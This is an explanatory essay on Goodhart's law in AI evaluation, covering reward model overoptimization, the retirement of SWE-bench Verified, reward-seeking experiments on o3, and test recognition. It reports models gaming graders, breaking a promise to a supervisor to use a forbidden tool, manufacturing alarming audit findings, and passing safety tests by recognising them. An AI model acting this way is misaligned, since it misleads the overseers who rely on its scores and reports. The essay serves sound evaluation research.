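A buyer who relies on a benchmark between trials assumes that its scores still predict real outcomes as well as they did when somebody last checked. That assumption can fail once developers train their systems to raise the score.

### Goodhart's law

Social scientists first described this problem in organisations. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), a title that Mullainathan and Obermeyer later adapted. Universities, for instance, hoped professors would teach well but rewarded them mainly for publishing research.

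In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart noted in a paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics, and added that pressure on a measure can distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the pupils answers to questions from the final test.

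Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score partly means choosing luck. The student who comes top in one exam usually does a little worse in the next.
- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk.
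- *Causal*: changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. The drugs in the CAST trial suppressed extra heartbeats but did not save lives.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with a different aim exploits the measure. If recorded diagnoses raise a patient's priority for a nurse, a clinic may start recording more of them.

The regressional effect is the mildest. Suppose a proxy is the true quality plus an unrelated error, both following normal curves. For someone whose proxy score is x above average, the expected true quality is above average by

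x × σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(error))

If the two variances are equal, a candidate who scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average. Choosing higher scorers still brings real gains, but they are smaller than the gains in score. The other mechanisms can make further effort on the proxy useless or harmful.

### Too much of a learned reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries different actions, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, the grader is often a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

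Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise against such a proxy. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much. They then trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices between answers and used these as the proxies. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the large model's score, the "true" reward, rose and then fell.

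The simplest method they tried was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest. They measured how far this moves the chosen answers from the model's usual ones with

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

and found that the gain in true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the slope, α − 2βd, to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. The table shows what happens with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

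| Answers generated | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

A developer who saw only the proxy's score would keep generating more answers and lose most of the gain. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls.

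Larger reward models gave a higher peak. In the example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the peak by a quarter and moves it from about 150 answers to about 1,400. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

More data could help here because the large model's choices were correct by definition, but it would not remove a mistake that real raters share, such as preferring a confident wrong answer.

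Researchers have since looked for ways to delay or avoid the fall. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) scored answers with several reward models and gave lower scores to answers on which the models disagreed. This method almost eliminated the fall when picking the best of many answers, but it can't correct an error that all the reward models share.

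Another common precaution is to penalise a system for moving far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. A system can then earn an extremely high reward while staying close to its original behaviour and being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, optimisation does make the system more useful.

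Whether a proxy stays good under training also depends on what the grader is asked to judge. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. One of their first rewards was adapted from an existing auditing tool's score for how concerning a finding was. Another rewarded the auditor on targets with a planted behaviour to find. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards that compared two investigations of the same target were more robust, and including harmless targets in training kept false alarms rare.

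### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Some proxies last for years. After a decade of work on ImageNet, models with higher scores still tended to do better on new photographs, perhaps because researchers mostly used the test set to choose between designs and did not train on it directly. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, was a standard measure of leading models for 18 months.

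OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for dropping it, one of which is that models had seen some of the answers. The problems come from public projects that many companies use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

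The other reason is that many tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. Another problem described one bug, but its tests also checked fixes for two others.

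These two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix may know details that a good programmer could not work out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included the unstated detail that the tests required, along with the software version that introduced it.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult problems in the audit, but it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A programmer who solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. The faulty problems can account for at most 23% of the failures of a model that fails 70% of the set, but up to 86% for a model that fails only 19.1%. Faults that hardly mattered when models were weaker can therefore account for most of the differences between strong models, even though the test has not changed.

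Epoch AI, a research group that independently runs the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. It had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors. The tests are also too lenient, as METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass.

### When training teaches a model about its grader

Training on a reward can go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) uses *reward hacking* for unintended actions that earn a high reward, and *reward-seeking* for reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. A well-known example of reward hacking is a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points, though it had no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well, for instance if it refrains from cheating on a coding task because the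 grader would probably notice.

This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions give the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents according to which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code, while users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The measure is

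share using double quotes when the grader prefers them − share using double quotes when users prefer them

A positive result means the model follows the grader more than the users. The main results use log-odds instead of percentages because a share near 0% or 100% can't move much further toward that limit.

Researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified which of these each model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

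Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader more when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The models' behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

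In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw any documents, so the 9% is the more striking figure. The late version could keep its promise, and usually did when it had learned the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred it to finish the task.

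OpenAI did not release these intermediate versions as products. The effect also varies between models. Researchers compared two open models with versions trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji's December 2026 report on a course project, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. More reinforcement learning can therefore increase reward-seeking, but doesn't always.

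### Why varied training may not help

A developer can weaken a shortcut that a model has learned for reading X-rays by adding training data from hospitals where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. This doesn't work well against reward-seeking, because the grader determines which answers earn a reward, so a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement never loses reward in training for doing so.

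*Physics of RL*, which describes a simple mathematical model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, if a system makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward at most 1,000 times. If the same attempts cover 1,000 kinds of task, each trick can earn a reward at most ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can still earn one on every attempt.

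Reward-seeking and trying to do what the user wants are both useful on every kind of task, so task variety alone doesn't favor either one. Reward-seeking has the advantage only where the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict. Reducing those mistakes should therefore matter more than limiting the variety of tasks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of argument into a general framework for quantifying how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. If that holds for the largest training runs, developers could measure the pressure towards an unwanted trait before it becomes common.

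Some developers add a monitor that penalises cheating during training, but the monitor's verdict is also a proxy. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that a monitor can work early in training and later miss the cheating that remains. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that they remove after training. In their experiments, this prevented some cheating that the monitor could not detect, though they tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

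### When a model recognises a test

Some models can sometimes tell that a task is a test rather than real use. Højmark and colleagues give hand-picked examples from models' written reasoning, which show that this happens but not how often. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for a broader ability, awareness of one's own situation, as "weakly implausible" for systems available up to mid-2025, but the rating depended on how strictly they scored the studies.

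A pass is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models recognise the test even occasionally. Suppose half of all models are safe, and a safe model passes 99% of the time. An unsafe model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and always passes if it does.

| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passes is safe |
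|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 62% |
| 80% | 84% | 54% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, a pass provides almost no information, and repeating the test would not help. A failure is still informative unless models always recognize the test. If they recognize it 80% of the time, unsafe models fail 16% of the time and safe ones 1%, so a model that fails has a 94% chance of being unsafe.

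### Renewing the measure

Developers can respond to these problems by replacing a benchmark that is no longer useful or by keeping its questions private. OpenAI recommends both. It switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs that models had seen the answers, and it wants experts to write more tests privately.

FrontierCode goes further by changing what the grader checks. Its developer, Cognition, sells an AI coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the benchmark's central question as whether a project's maintainer would accept the code. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. In the second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a solution scores zero if it fails any essential requirement. Otherwise, its score depends on a weighted list of criteria, some of which are not in the instructions,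 such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs.

In 80% of the tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project made, so remembering the original change may be less useful. The table compares scores for five of the eight models Cognition lists.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
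| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place among the eight to sixth. Cognition built it by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning, according to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one, so the gain from that training carried over. This suggests that SWE-2 didn't fall in rank because its training suited the old version too well. The new tasks are also larger and the standards higher, which could explain why weaker models lost more.

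FrontierCode's criteria are still a proxy, because no maintainer decides whether to merge each solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info". Because the questions are secret, outsiders also can't check them for faults.

Replacing test questions with new ones works best against memorised answers. It does much less against a bias in the grader, because a grader that marks the new questions in the same way will reward the same mistakes. It also doesn't help if a model can recognise the new questions as a test.

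### Signs that a proxy has expired

To find out whether a proxy still works, a developer needs a better measure that plays no part in training. For a coding benchmark, maintainers could judge a random sample of passing changes when the benchmark is new, then judge another sample every few months. If they accepted 80% of passing changes at first and only 70% later, a pass would have lost some of its meaning. Detecting that difference takes about

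7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.1² ≈ 290

changes in each sample. The maintainers should also judge some of the old changes again, without knowing which are old, in case their own standards have shifted.

More specific checks can point to the cause. If a model does much better on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, it has probably memorised answers. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the better measure falls, the developer has optimised too far and should go back to an earlier version. If behaviour changes when researchers change only the information a model has about its grader, a high score may depend on that grader being present. A proxy that passes all these checks after heavy training deserves more trust than one that nobody has used in training.

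Developers also have to limit how they use the better measure. If they test 50 versions of a model against it and release the one that does best, they are optimising for that measure too, and will need new cases to find out how good the chosen version is.
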